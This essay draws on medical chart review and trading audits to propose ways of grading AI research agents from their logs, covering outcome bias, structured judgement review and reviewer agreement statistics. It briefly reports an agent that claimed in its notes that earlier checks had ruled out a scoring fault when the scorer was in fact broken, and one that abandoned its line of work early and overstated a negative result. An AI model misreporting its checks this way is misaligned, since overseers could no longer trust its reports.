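# Retrospective decision review in medicine and finance as a model for grading AI research agents

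## Judging a decision from its record

Retrospective review means judging past decisions from the record they left. Doctors read old patient files to judge whether the care was good, and investment firms review completed trades. Experts can do the same with an AI research agent, a system that plans and runs research over many steps with little human help. The agent leaves a log of its inputs, written reasoning, actions and results. A reviewer looks in the log for decision points, where the agent chose between courses of action.

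*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had six days to work out how to detect when a TabPFN has become less accurate, a question taken from an unpublished paper. A TabPFN is a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, and its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the old. The agent's idea was to detect the fall from signals inside the network, such as its attention or gradients. It tried a few such signals in small experiments, mostly on artificial shifts in the data, and they failed. Within fourteen hours, with over a hundred left, it had decided to abandon all six approaches it had considered. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

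Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, reviewed the agent's version. He said that inferring a general impossibility from a few failed signals was a "proof by example" fallacy, and he gave the paper the lowest mark for quality. He also wrote that, in his experience, those signals don't work. How should an expert who reads the log grade the choice to drop them?

There is a case for dropping the signals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) points out that researchers often use a small experiment to decide whether a larger one is worth running, and the benchmark *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) has a task that tests an agent's "courage to quit" an unproductive direction. But *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that first experiments almost never work and that a subtle bug is the more likely explanation. In *SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cases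 in which senior researchers corrected an agent's plan, the answer depends on the evidence. It counts rejecting several claims after one immature experiment as an error, but not stopping because the budget has actually run out. The TabPFN agent finished with 59% of its budget for model calls unspent. Dropping the signals was a poor choice given the evidence and budget it had, even though they turn out to be useless.

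### Decision quality and outcome

That verdict depends on separating the quality of a decision from its outcome. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker could know at the time, regardless of what happened afterward.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man whose chest pain keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the higher figure applies to those who survive surgery, operating gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, against 10 without it. His physician operates. The man recovers in one version of the story and dies in another. The decision is equally good in both because nothing else differs.

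A trade works the same way. Suppose a trader can take a position with a 60% chance of gaining $2,000 and a 40% chance of losing $1,000, and the firm can easily bear the loss. The average gain is 0.6 × 2,000 − 0.4 × 1,000 = $800, so taking the position is a good decision even though it loses money 40% of the time.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Good decision | Medicine: the bypass patient recovers. Trading: the trader takes the position and gains $2,000. Research: an agent checks its scoring code before dropping an idea, finds a bug, and the idea works. | Medicine: the bypass patient dies. Trading: the same position loses $1,000. Research: an agent drops an idea after a careful, well-sized test, and the idea was right after all. |
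| Bad decision | Medicine: a doctor withholds a clot-dissolving drug from an ideal candidate, who lives anyway. Trading: a trader takes the other side of those odds and wins. Research: the TabPFN agent drops its signals after weak tests, and they are in fact useless. | Medicine: the doctor withholds the drug and the patient dies. Trading: the trader takes the other side and loses $2,000. Research: an agent drops a correct idea after one run with a hidden bug. |

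In research, the columns need care because a negative finding can be a good result if it teaches something. Kanke had agents set a pass mark for each experiment in advance. On one topic, four experiments tested the same claim, and all three reviewers (AI models) read all four results as support for it. Three of the experiments had a pass mark of a 5-percentage-point difference and passed, while the fourth had a mark of 8 points and failed. A reviewer who graded by passes and failures would have marked down the fourth experiment even though it found the same thing as the other three.

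The outcome can still be evidence of a decision's quality. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker had from information the reviewer also has. When the record omits most of what the decision maker knew, a disastrous outcome is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. Once the reviewer has all the relevant information, the outcome of a single decision gives no further evidence of its quality. Letting it affect the grade anyway is outcome bias. The related hindsight bias makes the outcome seem more foreseeable than it was.

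### Who reviews what, and why

In chart review, a doctor or trained nurse reads a patient's record after the care has ended. Often the aim is to measure the quality of care. McGlynn (2003) checked two years of records from adults in 12 US metropolitan areas against 439 indicators of quality and found that the patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, has doctors review other doctors' work. Insurers run a rougher check, mostly of billing data, that focuses on what they pay for. Charts are also reviewed in malpractice suits to assign blame.

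A morbidity and mortality conference is a regular hospital meeting to discuss deaths and complications. Typically someone from the team that treated the patient presents the case, and colleagues ask what the team could have done differently. The stated purpose is to learn, though the presenter may well feel judged. Because cases are selected for their bad outcomes, lucky mistakes (the lower left cell of the table) hardly ever come up.

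Trading audits review past orders and executions. Compliance staff look for trades that broke a rule or a client's instructions, in order to assign blame. Analysts compare the trader's decision with a counterfactual, an alternative choice such as trading immediately at the price on the screen when the order arrived. Firms use the difference in price to measure costs and teach traders, and sometimes to set pay. Firms have an advantage over hospitals here, because market prices show roughly what the alternative would have brought, while nobody can observe how the bypass patient would have fared without surgery.

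How much error is acceptable in a review depends on its purpose. Random errors in individual ratings mostly cancel in an average over hundreds of charts, but a bonus or a malpractice verdict may depend on a single rating.

### Process, outcome and the record

*Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), a reprint of a 1966 paper, separates the outcome of care (recovery, restored function, survival) from the process of care (the history the doctors took, the tests they ordered, and their grounds for the diagnosis and treatment). A third category, structure, covers staff, equipment and organisation. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality, still sorts measures into these three categories. Decision quality is narrower than process, since a surgeon can choose the right operation and then perform it badly.

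Outcomes have the advantage that few people dispute the value of survival, and Donabedian calls them the "ultimate validators" of care. But they depend on much besides the doctor, they can take decades to appear, and a hospital can't learn from a death rate which step went wrong. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a research agent's run can likewise fail at many points, so its final result alone does not show which choices were appropriate.

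Brook, McGlynn and Cleary (1996), in *Quality of Health Care*, report a comparison that shows how much this matters. When reviewers checked the process of care against written criteria, they found that 2% of patients had received adequate care. When reviewers asked whether better care could have improved the outcome, they judged care adequate for 63%. Brook and colleagues think the 2% figure is right, provided the criteria are sound, because many patients get better without all the care they need, and most people with heart attacks, for example, survive even untreated.

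Not everyone accepted this. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (1979) quotes a committee that wanted quality assessments tied to measured results, and the dissent of one member, Mildred Morehead, who thought outcomes already got too much emphasis. The committee had a point, since a process criterion is of little use unless following it makes patients better off. Medicine can often test that in a clinical trial. There is far less evidence about which research habits lead to good findings.

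Judging the process also requires a complete and accurate record. Donabedian notes an old concern that a reviewer may be rating the record instead of the care. In a Michigan study of hospital stays, interviews with the attending doctors added information that changed the evaluation in 12.6% of cases. Some records are also wrong. In one hospital, the pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb lining, in 60 to 65% of tissue samples, while an auditor put the true rate between 5 and 8%. Donabedian argues that a doctor who reasons well from such a report may still earn a good mark if the reviewer is grading the reasoning.

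Agent logs are usually fuller than patient charts, but they can contain the same kind of error. In one project that Sun and colleagues describe, a small language model scored zero on 480 coding items. The agent claimed in its notes that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault, and it planned to move to a larger model. But the scorer had skipped the step that extracts the answer from the model's text, and regrading the same outputs found 70 correct answers. The agent has a weaker excuse than the doctor with the false pathology report, because it could have checked the faulty code in its own project files.

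### Explicit, implicit and structured implicit review

In explicit review, the reviewer checks the record against criteria written beforehand. For a patient with diabetes, Brook and colleagues suggest asking whether an ophthalmologist examined the eyes that year and whether a professional examined the feet. In implicit review, the reviewer reads the record and gives an expert opinion. In one study of hospital care, physicians were told to judge the care by whether they would have treated the patient the same way. In structured implicit review, a fixed form lists what to examine and rate, and the expert decides the verdict. *Outpatient Care* (Broder, Oken and colleagues, 2002) presents such a form, developed as part of an effort to improve Medicare's reviews.

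For the TabPFN agent, an explicit criterion might be "tested the idea on at least one real shift in the data before dropping it". In an implicit review, the expert would just say whether dropping the idea was reasonable. With a structured form, the expert might use their own judgment to rate specific points, such as how strong the test was, whether the agent looked for bugs and whether the remaining time justified another try.

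Donabedian (1981), in *Advantages and Limitations of Explicit Criteria*, writes that explicit criteria are consistent, inexpensive, and open to challenge in a way that a private opinion is not. The most serious criticism, which he takes from Morehead, is that they may make reviews more reliable but less valid, because reviewers agree more but on something further from quality. A fixed list is also poorly suited to cases its writers did not foresee.

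Two cases from Sun and colleagues show how that could happen in research. In one, the agent wanted to start a new measurement at 200 items per cell, when it would have been better to try 20 first. In the other, it wanted three short training runs, when a single full-length run would have been better. A rule that always favoured small pilots or always favoured big experiments would get one of these cases wrong. Donabedian sided with Morehead in trusting an expert who reads the whole record. He thought explicit criteria were most useful for picking out the cases that need a closer look.

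### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

Expert reviewers' ratings are harder to trust when the reviewers disagree. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which independent reviewers give the same records the same ratings. The simplest measure, the share of records on which they agree, overstates reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other, because reviewers would then often agree by chance.

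Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 agent logs, and each calls 90 of them "sound" and 10 "unsound".

| | Reviewer B: sound | Reviewer B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: sound | 84 | 6 |
| Reviewer A: unsound | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 logs, so raw agreement is 0.88. But two people who handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the logs and both say "unsound" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance alone gives 0.82. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

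kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each reviewer had split the logs evenly between the two verdicts, the same raw agreement of 0.88 would have given a kappa of 0.76.

The low figure matters because the reviewers mostly disagreed about which logs were unsound. At least one reviewer flagged 16 logs, but both flagged only 4. Reviewer B passed six of the ten logs that reviewer A failed. If a laboratory used these verdicts to reward an agent in training, or to decide which agent to trust, the result would depend heavily on who read the log.

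Older medical figures require the same caution. Donabedian cites two judges who sorted hospital cases into two classes and agreed on 78% of them. Kappa would be 0.56 if both judges had split the cases evenly, but 0.31 if both had put 80% of them in one class.

Kappa suits categories. For scores on a scale, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between records:

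ICC = variance between records / (variance between records + variance from reviewers)

The reviewers' part of the variation in scores includes random slips and severity, a reviewer's steady tendency to rate everything higher or lower than others do. In *Implicit Review Instrument to Evaluate Quality of Care* (Marcin, Romano and colleagues, 2018), four emergency physicians rated each of 620 children's records on a structured form, and the ICC for their average score was 0.49. The standard conversion to a single reviewer gives 0.49 / (4 − 3 × 0.49), or about 0.19, so roughly four fifths of the variation in one physician's scores came from something other than the records. Yet raw agreement was high, with a record counted as agreed when all four scores fell within a three-point range. Both findings can hold if most of the children got care of about the same standard, because there would be little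 real difference between the records to measure.

### Agreement and being right

Reliability is whether reviewers agree with each other, and validity is whether their ratings match what they are meant to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because when two reviewers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. But high reliability doesn't guarantee validity. The broken scorer would have returned the same zeros on every rerun, and any number of doctors could have read the false pathology report and agreed on the diagnosis.

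Reviewers can also share a blind spot. Sun and colleagues asked five AI models to choose between an agent's original plan and a senior researcher's correction. On 49 of 248 cases all five picked the original, whichever plan came first. Agreement there was perfect and, if the senior researchers were right, so was the error. (The benchmark deliberately leaves out most of the cases on which models' answers hardly vary, so the share says little about research decisions in general.)

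Testing whether reviewers' scores are valid requires a standard outside the reviewers. Marcin and colleagues compared their physicians' scores with explicit criteria for four conditions and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.38. This gives the scores some support, but both measures are imperfect, so it is hard to tell which one is wrong when they disagree. Outcomes across many cases can also serve as a standard. Brook and colleagues report that hospitals in the bottom quarter on explicit process criteria had 5 to 6 more deaths per 100 patients admitted than those in the top quarter, after adjustment for how the patients differed on arrival. Reviewers of agent logs could try the same check. No single result settles the grade of a decision, but over several hundred comparable decisions, the ones they rated sound should turn out well more often than the ones they rated unsound.

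## How a structured form guides the reviewer of a patient record

The share of patients who seem to have received adequate care depends heavily on how reviewers judge it. Brook and Appel (1973) judged the care of 296 patients by five methods, and the 2% and 63% mentioned earlier were their lowest and highest results. The methods differ in whether the reviewer looks at process, outcome or both, and in whether there are written criteria. *Quality of Health Care* describes them roughly like this:

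| | Implicit review | Explicit review |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Was the process of care adequate? | How many of the listed steps did the patient receive? (2% adequate) |
| Outcome | Could better care have improved the outcome? (63% adequate) | Did patients do as well as a tested model predicts for good care? |
| Both | Was the care acceptable overall? | |

In the explicit outcome method, experts predict the results in advance. They might say that 95% of a group of diabetes patients should reach a normal blood-sugar reading after a year of excellent care, and 75% after a year of average care. They then compare the actual percentage with both predictions.

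A checklist can be strict simply because it is long. Suppose doctors do each of 20 listed things for 90% of patients, and the misses are independent. Only about 12% of patients then get all 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Whether the other 88% are judged to have had inadequate care depends on the chosen pass mark.

Methods that differ this much in how they rate the level of care can still rank providers in the same order. *Quality of Health Care* describes one comparison in which implicit review of process, explicit process criteria and adjusted death rates all ranked teaching hospitals first, other urban hospitals second and rural hospitals last. So a laboratory could compare two research agents with either a strict or a lenient method, as long as it used the same one for both. But it couldn't use the resulting percentage to decide whether an agent's choices are good enough to go unsupervised.

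### From a rating to a written judgement

*Structured implicit review for physician implicit measurement of quality of care* (Kahn, 1989), an 85-page note from the US research institute RAND, presented an early form for structured implicit review, with guidelines for using it. The note was for the agency that ran Medicare, which wanted to know whether a new way of paying hospitals had harmed care.

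Reviewers used the form on the records of 1,366 Medicare patients with one of five conditions, such as pneumonia or a broken hip. *Changes in quality of care for five diseases measured by implicit review* (1990) reports that the share of patients who received poor or very poor care fell from 25% in 1981–82 to 12% in 1985–86. It also reports that 30% of the patients with very poor care died within 30 days of admission, compared with 17% of those with very good care. This gap suggests that the ratings measured real differences in care. But a hospital record usually shows whether the patient died there, and a reviewer who knows that may rate the care lower. *Guidelines for Structured Implicit Review of the Quality of Hospital Care* (Rubin, Kahn and colleagues, 1990) then adapted the form so that doctors could use it for a wide range of medical and surgical conditions.

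In *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013) object that such forms produce a score without reasons. A score is enough for a national survey, but ward staff who learn only that their care scored 2 don't know what to change. In their method, the reviewer therefore divides the hospital stay into three phases (admission, initial management and later management), writes a short comment on the quality of care in each, and scores it from 1 to 6. The reviewer then comments on the care as a whole and scores that separately.

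| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 6 | Excellent care that met current best practice |
| 5 | Good care, short of best practice in one or two minor areas |
| 4 | Satisfactory care, short in more than two minor areas |
| 3 | Short of best practice in one significant area |
| 2 | Short in more than one significant area, without potential to harm the patient |
| 1 | Short in one or more significant areas, with potential or actual harm to the patient |

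The definitions help, though the reviewer still has to decide what counts as significant. The bottom score also reflects harm as well as the lapse itself, so a single significant lapse can earn a 3 or a 1 depending on whether it could have hurt the patient. It's fair to count potential harm, because a doctor can often foresee it. But counting actual harm that nobody could have foreseen lowers the grade because of bad luck.

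Forty doctors training as specialists tried the method on 1,566 records from 20 English hospitals. The patients had heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each doctor reviewed 30 to 40 records from their own hospital, and only one doctor read each record. Hutchinson and colleagues then studied the comments on the 119 patients who died. Of the comments that judged the care, 83% did so explicitly, such as one that called a dose of a heart-failure drug "pitiful". The rest implied a judgement, such as "No ABGs" (no arterial blood gas test) for a patient who was short of oxygen.

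The comments mostly matched the scores. Among patients with an overall score of 1, negative comments outnumbered positive ones by nearly four to one, and among those with a 6, positive comments outnumbered negative ones by 21 to one. The same person wrote the comment and chose the score, so this match shows that reviewers were consistent with themselves but doesn't show that they were right.

Written reasons are most useful when they don't match the score. One reviewer scored the care of a man with lung disease 4, 4 and 2 for its three phases and 3 overall. The reviewer wrote that staff attributed his breathlessness to anxiety and switched him to inhalers too soon, and that nobody considered intensive care. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that a 2 overall might have been fairer. They would have had no grounds to question the 3 if the form had recorded nothing else.

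These reviewers also showed little sign of marking care down because the patient had died. They rated care below satisfactory for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived.

### Structured Judgement Review

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in the UK, adopted this approach for a national programme under the name Structured Judgement Review. Hutchinson wrote the guide for reviewers. The College's *National Mortality Case Record Review (NMCRR) programme resources* (2020) present explicit written statements as the way to make a judgement reproducible. The evidence that they do this is mixed, as the next section explains.

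Great Western Hospitals, an English hospital trust, reproduces the 2016 form in its *Learning from Deaths; Mortality Policy & Operational Processes*. The form has more phases than the earlier version: admission and roughly the first 24 hours, ongoing care, care during a procedure, care around an operation, and end-of-life care. Patient Safety Learning's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016), a summary of the guide, notes that not every phase applies to every patient.

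For each phase that applies, the reviewer writes an explicit judgement of whether the care followed current good practice and rates it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The reviewer does the same for the care overall, then rates the quality of the record on the same scale. Rating the record separately helps with Donabedian's old worry that reviewers may be grading the paperwork. A doctor whose notes are thin can get a 2 for the record and still get a higher rating for the care.

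Next the reviewer ticks any of eight types of problem, such as diagnosis, medication or monitoring, and records whether each one led to harm (no, probably or yes). Recording harm separately improves on the six-point scale, but the five grades have no definitions beyond their names, so reviewers need some other way to decide where "poor" ends and "adequate" begins.

### The form filled in

In an invented case, a 74-year-old man reaches the emergency department at 8 p.m. with a fever and low oxygen. Doctors X-ray his chest, diagnose pneumonia, and start oxygen and antibiotics within an hour. He is stable through the next day. That night the nurses record his breathing rate as 20 breaths a minute at 10 p.m., 26 at 1 a.m. and 32 at 4 a.m., but nobody calls a doctor until 6 a.m. He moves to intensive care and gets worse despite full treatment. The team tells his family that he is dying and keeps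 him comfortable. He dies on the fifth day.

| Part of the form | Reviewer's entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and first 24 hours | Pneumonia recognised quickly. Antibiotics and oxygen within the hour. Good care. | 4 |
| Ongoing care | Breathing rate climbed for six hours and nobody called a doctor until two hours after that. Unacceptable delay. Care after the call was appropriate. | 2 |
| Procedure; care around an operation | Does not apply. | – |
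| End-of-life care | Family told clearly and in good time. Breathlessness very well controlled. | 5 |
| Overall | Good care at the start and end, but staff missed the main warning sign while there was still time to act on it. | 2 |
| Quality of the record | Times and observations complete. | 4 |
| Problems | Clinical monitoring. Led to harm: probably. | |

The scores for the three phases average 3.7, but the reviewer gives an overall score of 2 because good end-of-life care doesn't make up for the missed warning. Hutchinson and colleagues also advise against averaging. In one of their cases, care was excellent until moments before the patient died.

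At Great Western Hospitals, a score of 1 or 2 for any phase leads to an incident report and a higher-level review. Only a second-stage reviewer then judges whether the death was avoidable, on a six-point scale from "definitely avoidable" to "definitely not avoidable". Here the reviewer might choose "possibly avoidable but not very likely", since severe pneumonia kills some patients who get help at once, though the care on the second night would still deserve its 2.

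Another reviewer could reasonably give ongoing care a 1 if they thought a breathing rate of 32 requires an immediate call. But a reviewer who wrote "stable until 6 a.m." would have missed two entries in the chart.

### Training the reviewers

Good training teaches reviewers not to miss entries in the record, but it doesn't try to settle whether a score should be 1 or 2. The same distinction applies to a research log. A reviewer who overlooks that the TabPFN agent had over a hundred hours left has misread the log, but two experts who both noticed it may still disagree about how much more testing the idea deserved.

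Broder and colleagues intended reviewers to use their outpatient form after a formal training session, and Hutchinson and colleagues trained their reviewers, who were doctors, for a full day. The doctors heard how the method works and reviewed a set of notes in pairs with a tutor. Then they all judged the same anonymised record and compared their findings in small groups. The tutors repeatedly pressed them to state their judgements outright. Afterwards the doctors received national guidelines for their specialty and could phone a helpline. Hutchinson and colleagues would now add a check of each reviewer's first few comments and scores, partly because some people may never be comfortable writing that a colleague's care was poor.

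For *What's in a Number*, Saliba, Mor and colleagues (2026) recruited ten geriatricians and an advanced practice nurse to judge whether nursing homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs had been right to send residents to hospital, and trained them over more than a month. Each reviewer first got a manual, a form and one record to practise on. The reviewers then met for a day and a half. They went through the instructions and the first case, reviewed a second record individually and discussed every answer. Over the following month, each reviewed two more records, and a group call covered the items they had answered differently.

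The manual told reviewers which parts of the record to consult. The questions on the form came in a fixed order: the resident's usual health and wishes, what changed, what the staff did and how the resident responded. The reviewer said whether the hospital was the lowest safe level of care only after answering these questions. A reviewer who works in that order has at least looked at the relevant facts before reaching a verdict.

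Discussing where the thresholds lie may, however, lead the group to adopt the trainer's idea of "poor", and agreement will then rise whether or not the trainer is right. It helps to ask during the discussion whether two scores differ because one reviewer missed a fact. If so, that reviewer can correct the score. If both have the same facts, the trainer can clarify what the scale means and leave any remaining difference in the scores.

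### Ninety-six percent agreement on five charts

After training, Saliba and colleagues' 11 reviewers independently read the same five charts. They reached 96% agreement on whether the transfer was appropriate, 94% on whether poor treatment of the sudden illness had contributed to it, and 77% on the quality of longer-term and preventive care.

The 96% agreement proves little. In the main sample, the reviewers judged only 24 of 252 hospital admissions (9.5%) inappropriate. At that rate, they would agree by chance on 83% of charts (0.905² + 0.095²). If the five common charts were typical, 96% agreement would still mean a kappa of about 0.77, which is good, but there would also be a 61% chance (0.905⁵) that none of the five was an inappropriate transfer. Reviewers could then agree perfectly by writing "appropriate" every time without opening a chart, so the exercise might not have tested whether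 they could recognise a bad decision, which was the point of the review.

Each chart also makes up a fifth of the result, so one unusually easy or difficult case can change it a lot. The main sample can't settle the question because only one reviewer read each of its 252 records. A better test would use more charts and deliberately include enough doubtful transfers.

### Agreement differs from question to question

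*What’s in a Number* gave three different agreement figures for one form and one group of reviewers. A study of deaths after pancreatic surgery found a similar spread after correcting for chance. Brunner, Mücke and colleagues (2021), in *Proposal of a Standardized Questionnaire to Structure Clinical Peer Reviews of Mortality*, had two surgeons review all 86 such deaths at two German hospitals and build a questionnaire from what they found. Seven experienced surgeons then used it on 20 of the cases. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, depended on the question:

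| Question | Kappa among the seven surgeons |
|---|---|
| Did the death result from surgery or something else? | 0.72 |
| What category of cause killed the patient? | 0.53 |
| What category of surgical complication started it? | 0.46 |
| Which specific complication was it? | 0.42 |

Brunner and colleagues conclude that reliability falls as questions get more specific. Surgeons could agree that a join between two organs had failed but disagree about which complication it was. They also agreed less on whether the care could have been better. Yet their majority answer to that question matched the original review well (kappa 0.77), which suggests that pooling opinions cancelled some individual differences.

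These kappas may overstate the questionnaire's reliability. The seven surgeons worked from summaries that the first two had prepared, so everyone had the same selection of facts and nobody could miss an entry buried in a long chart. The figures are also rough because they come from only 20 cases, and the differences between the lower three could easily be due to chance. Still, a single reliability figure for a whole form can hide a question that reviewers answer very differently, so anyone using the form needs a figure for the question they intend to act on.

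### Checklists and free judgement

Nurses using explicit criteria and physicians using their own judgement can reach unrelated conclusions from the same chart. Weingart, Davis and colleagues (2002) compared the two kinds of review for 1,025 Medicare patients in California and Connecticut. A computer program had flagged a possible complication in the discharge data of most of these patients. Agreement between the two reviews on whether a complication had occurred, measured by kappa, was 0.36 for surgical patients and 0.59 for medical patients. Agreement on whether there was a problem with the quality of care was 0.00 for surgical patients and 0.13 for medical patients.

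For some types of complication, nurses found quality problems that physicians did not in up to 52% of cases, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Peer review organizations may need to reconsider*. This happened notably when surgical patients fell or broke a hip in hospital. Physicians found problems that nurses did not in up to 31% of cases, notably with bleeding after a procedure.

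Weingart and colleagues also looked at the physicians' explanations. Some said that the problem was unavoidable or had been there on admission, which is the kind of context an expert should supply. Others called it a small lapse in otherwise satisfactory care. That may be fair, but Weingart and colleagues suspect that physicians stop seeing a fault as substandard once it is widespread. Still others said that the lapse had caused no harm. They were judging the decision by its outcome, and a nurse ticking off criteria would not have accepted that excuse.

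The reviewers differed in profession as well as method, so the whole gap shouldn't be attributed to the method. In the early work on their form, Hutchinson and colleagues found that nurses tended to describe the course of care while physicians more often judged it. We also can't determine from a kappa of zero which group was right.

Simple rules do worst when the decision depends on circumstances. Saliba and colleagues compared their reviewers' judgments with a standard measure that labels hospital admissions "potentially avoidable" from the diagnosis codes in billing data. A code for heart failure doesn't show whether the nursing home could have treated the resident safely. Of 242 admissions, the measure flagged 29 and the reviewers judged 20 inappropriate. Only two admissions were on both lists, about as many as expected by chance (29 × 20 / 242 ≈ 2.4).

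A checklist can also miss harm that builds up from small faults. Among the deaths that Hutchinson and colleagues studied, reviewers attributed 12 of the low scores to poor management. Only one of those cases had a single main adverse event, while the others usually involved several smaller failures. Each failure might pass as minor on a checklist, but an expert who reads the record of the whole stay can see that together they left the patient without proper treatment.

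An expert who reviews a record without a set structure may skip part of it, forgive a fault because everyone commits it, or never give reasons for the verdict. A structured form works well against skipped parts and missing reasons, but less well against forgiven faults, since the reviewer still decides what is acceptable. Adding a few explicit criteria to the form would help with those, such as "a doctor saw the patient within 30 minutes of a breathing rate above 30". A reviewer who wants to excuse a failure then has to write down why.

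### Use across a health service

In 2017 the NHS, England's public health service, began requiring its trusts, which run hospitals and other services, to publish yearly figures on the deaths they had reviewed. Each trust had to estimate how many were more likely than not due to problems in care. *NHS ‘Learning from Deaths’ reports* (Brummell, Vindrola-Padros and colleagues, 2021) covers the first year's reports from all 222 trusts. The estimates ranged from 0% to 13% of deaths, with a median of 0.2%, and 22 trusts gave no figure.

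The trusts weren't all measuring the same thing, so that range can't be read as a ranking of hospitals. National guidance didn't say how to judge whether a death was due to problems in care. Half of the trusts mentioned using Structured Judgement Review, alone or with other methods, and the rest used something else. Even with Structured Judgement Review, the first-stage reviewer rates the care and leaves the question of avoidability to a second stage. Trusts also reviewed from 0.2% to 100% of their deaths, and they may have picked the ones that already looked suspicious.

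The written findings may have been more useful than the percentages. Brummell and colleagues found that 89% of trusts reported lessons, most often about poor communication. These trusts included 49 that had attributed no deaths to problems in care. This fits the purpose of the form, since a reviewer can find a delay worth fixing in the care of a patient who would have died anyway.

Careful review is hard to provide for every death. When a hospital asks for outside help, the Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) calls for at least two reviewers per case where possible, who judge it separately before they meet to agree on grades. The minimum fee for a single case is £11,000 plus tax. The College's current form makes the overall grades clearer than "adequate" or "poor" by defining good practice as what reviewers would accept from themselves, their trainees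 and their institution. Reviewers can also answer that the record doesn't contain enough information to judge.

Researchers have the same trouble comparing results as the trusts do. Griffey, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, still call retrospective record review the gold standard for research on medical error, but note that the rates studies find vary with the approach. In response, they offer a 44-item checklist of what to report, including the study design, the type of hospital and which patients were eligible. It doesn't favour any one method of review. Although SESAME is for research papers, the trusts' reports needed the same kind of detail, because a 0% from a trust that reviewed one death in 500 means much less than a 0% from a trust that reviewed them all.

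## How far trained reviewers agree, and why they differ

Doctors given a structured form and a day of training still disagree about the same record. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) measured how much of a rating depends on the record and how much on the reviewer.

The reviews covered two sets of hospital deaths. In the UK, 22 consultants (senior hospital doctors) reviewed the records of 191 patients over 65 who had come in with breathing problems. In the US, 13 physicians reviewed 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. Each record got about three and a half reviews on average. All the reviewers had training and used forms derived from the one Kahn presented in 1989. They judged whether each death was preventable, first on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and then as a likelihood from 0 to 100.

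### The parts of a rating

The analysis treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + record + reviewer severity + residual

Suppose the ratings average 17 out of 100. Reviewers on average rate one death 10 points above that, and one reviewer tends to rate every death 5 points higher than colleagues do. We would expect that reviewer to rate this death 32. If the actual rating is 50, the remaining 18 points are the residual.

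Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. If the parts of a rating are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings, so each part has a share of the total. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated these shares (rounding stops some rows from adding up to exactly 1):

| | Record | Reviewer severity | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, five categories | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
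| UK, 0–100 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| US, five categories | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| US, 0–100 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

The intraclass correlation for a single review is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases. In the UK, when reviewers rated how preventable deaths were, that share was only about a quarter. Even that quarter reflects how preventable the deaths would look to the average reviewer, who could be wrong.

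Differences in severity explain only a small part of the disagreement between reviewers. A hospital could work out how far each reviewer's average lies from everyone else's and subtract the difference, but even a perfect correction would only raise the reliability of a UK review from 0.27 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.58) = 0.32.

Most of the variation is in the residual, which has two sources. A reviewer may judge some cases more strictly or leniently than they usually do, like a generally lenient doctor who is strict about late antibiotics. The same reviewer might also rate the same record differently on another day, after sleeping badly or missing a page. No reviewer in either country rated the same record twice, so Manaseki-Holland and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the residual came from each source.

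### Why percentages did no better than five categories

A single review was no more reliable when reviewers rated preventability from 0 to 100 than when they used the five-point scale. The 0-to-100 scale does let a reviewer distinguish a death that was 55% likely to be preventable from one that was 80% likely, while both might be "probably yes" on the five-point scale.

A finer scale helps only if the categories hide distinctions on which reviewers agree. If one doctor rates a death at 10% and another rates it at 40%, it hardly matters that the first could have chosen 12%. A reviewer's choice of category already accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the percentages. Severity accounted for a smaller share of the variation when reviewers used percentages, but the residual accounted for a larger share, and the estimates are imprecise enough that both changes could be due to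 chance.

Every reviewer chose a category before giving a percentage and may have picked a number to match, which weakens the comparison. Reviewers who gave only percentages might have done better or worse. Still, there is little evidence here that a 100-point scale would much improve a form for grading an agent's decisions.

### Averaging independent reviews

Averaging several reviews reduces noise more dependably. Suppose *k* randomly chosen reviewers rate the same record independently. The record contributes the same amount to every rating, so averaging doesn't change its variance. Severity and the residual vary from rating to rating, so averaging divides their variance by *k*.

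Set the variance of a single rating to 1 and call the record's share *r*. The other parts then have a variance of 1 − *r*, and the reliability of the average is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Multiplying the top and bottom by *k* gives the usual form, known as the Spearman–Brown formula:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

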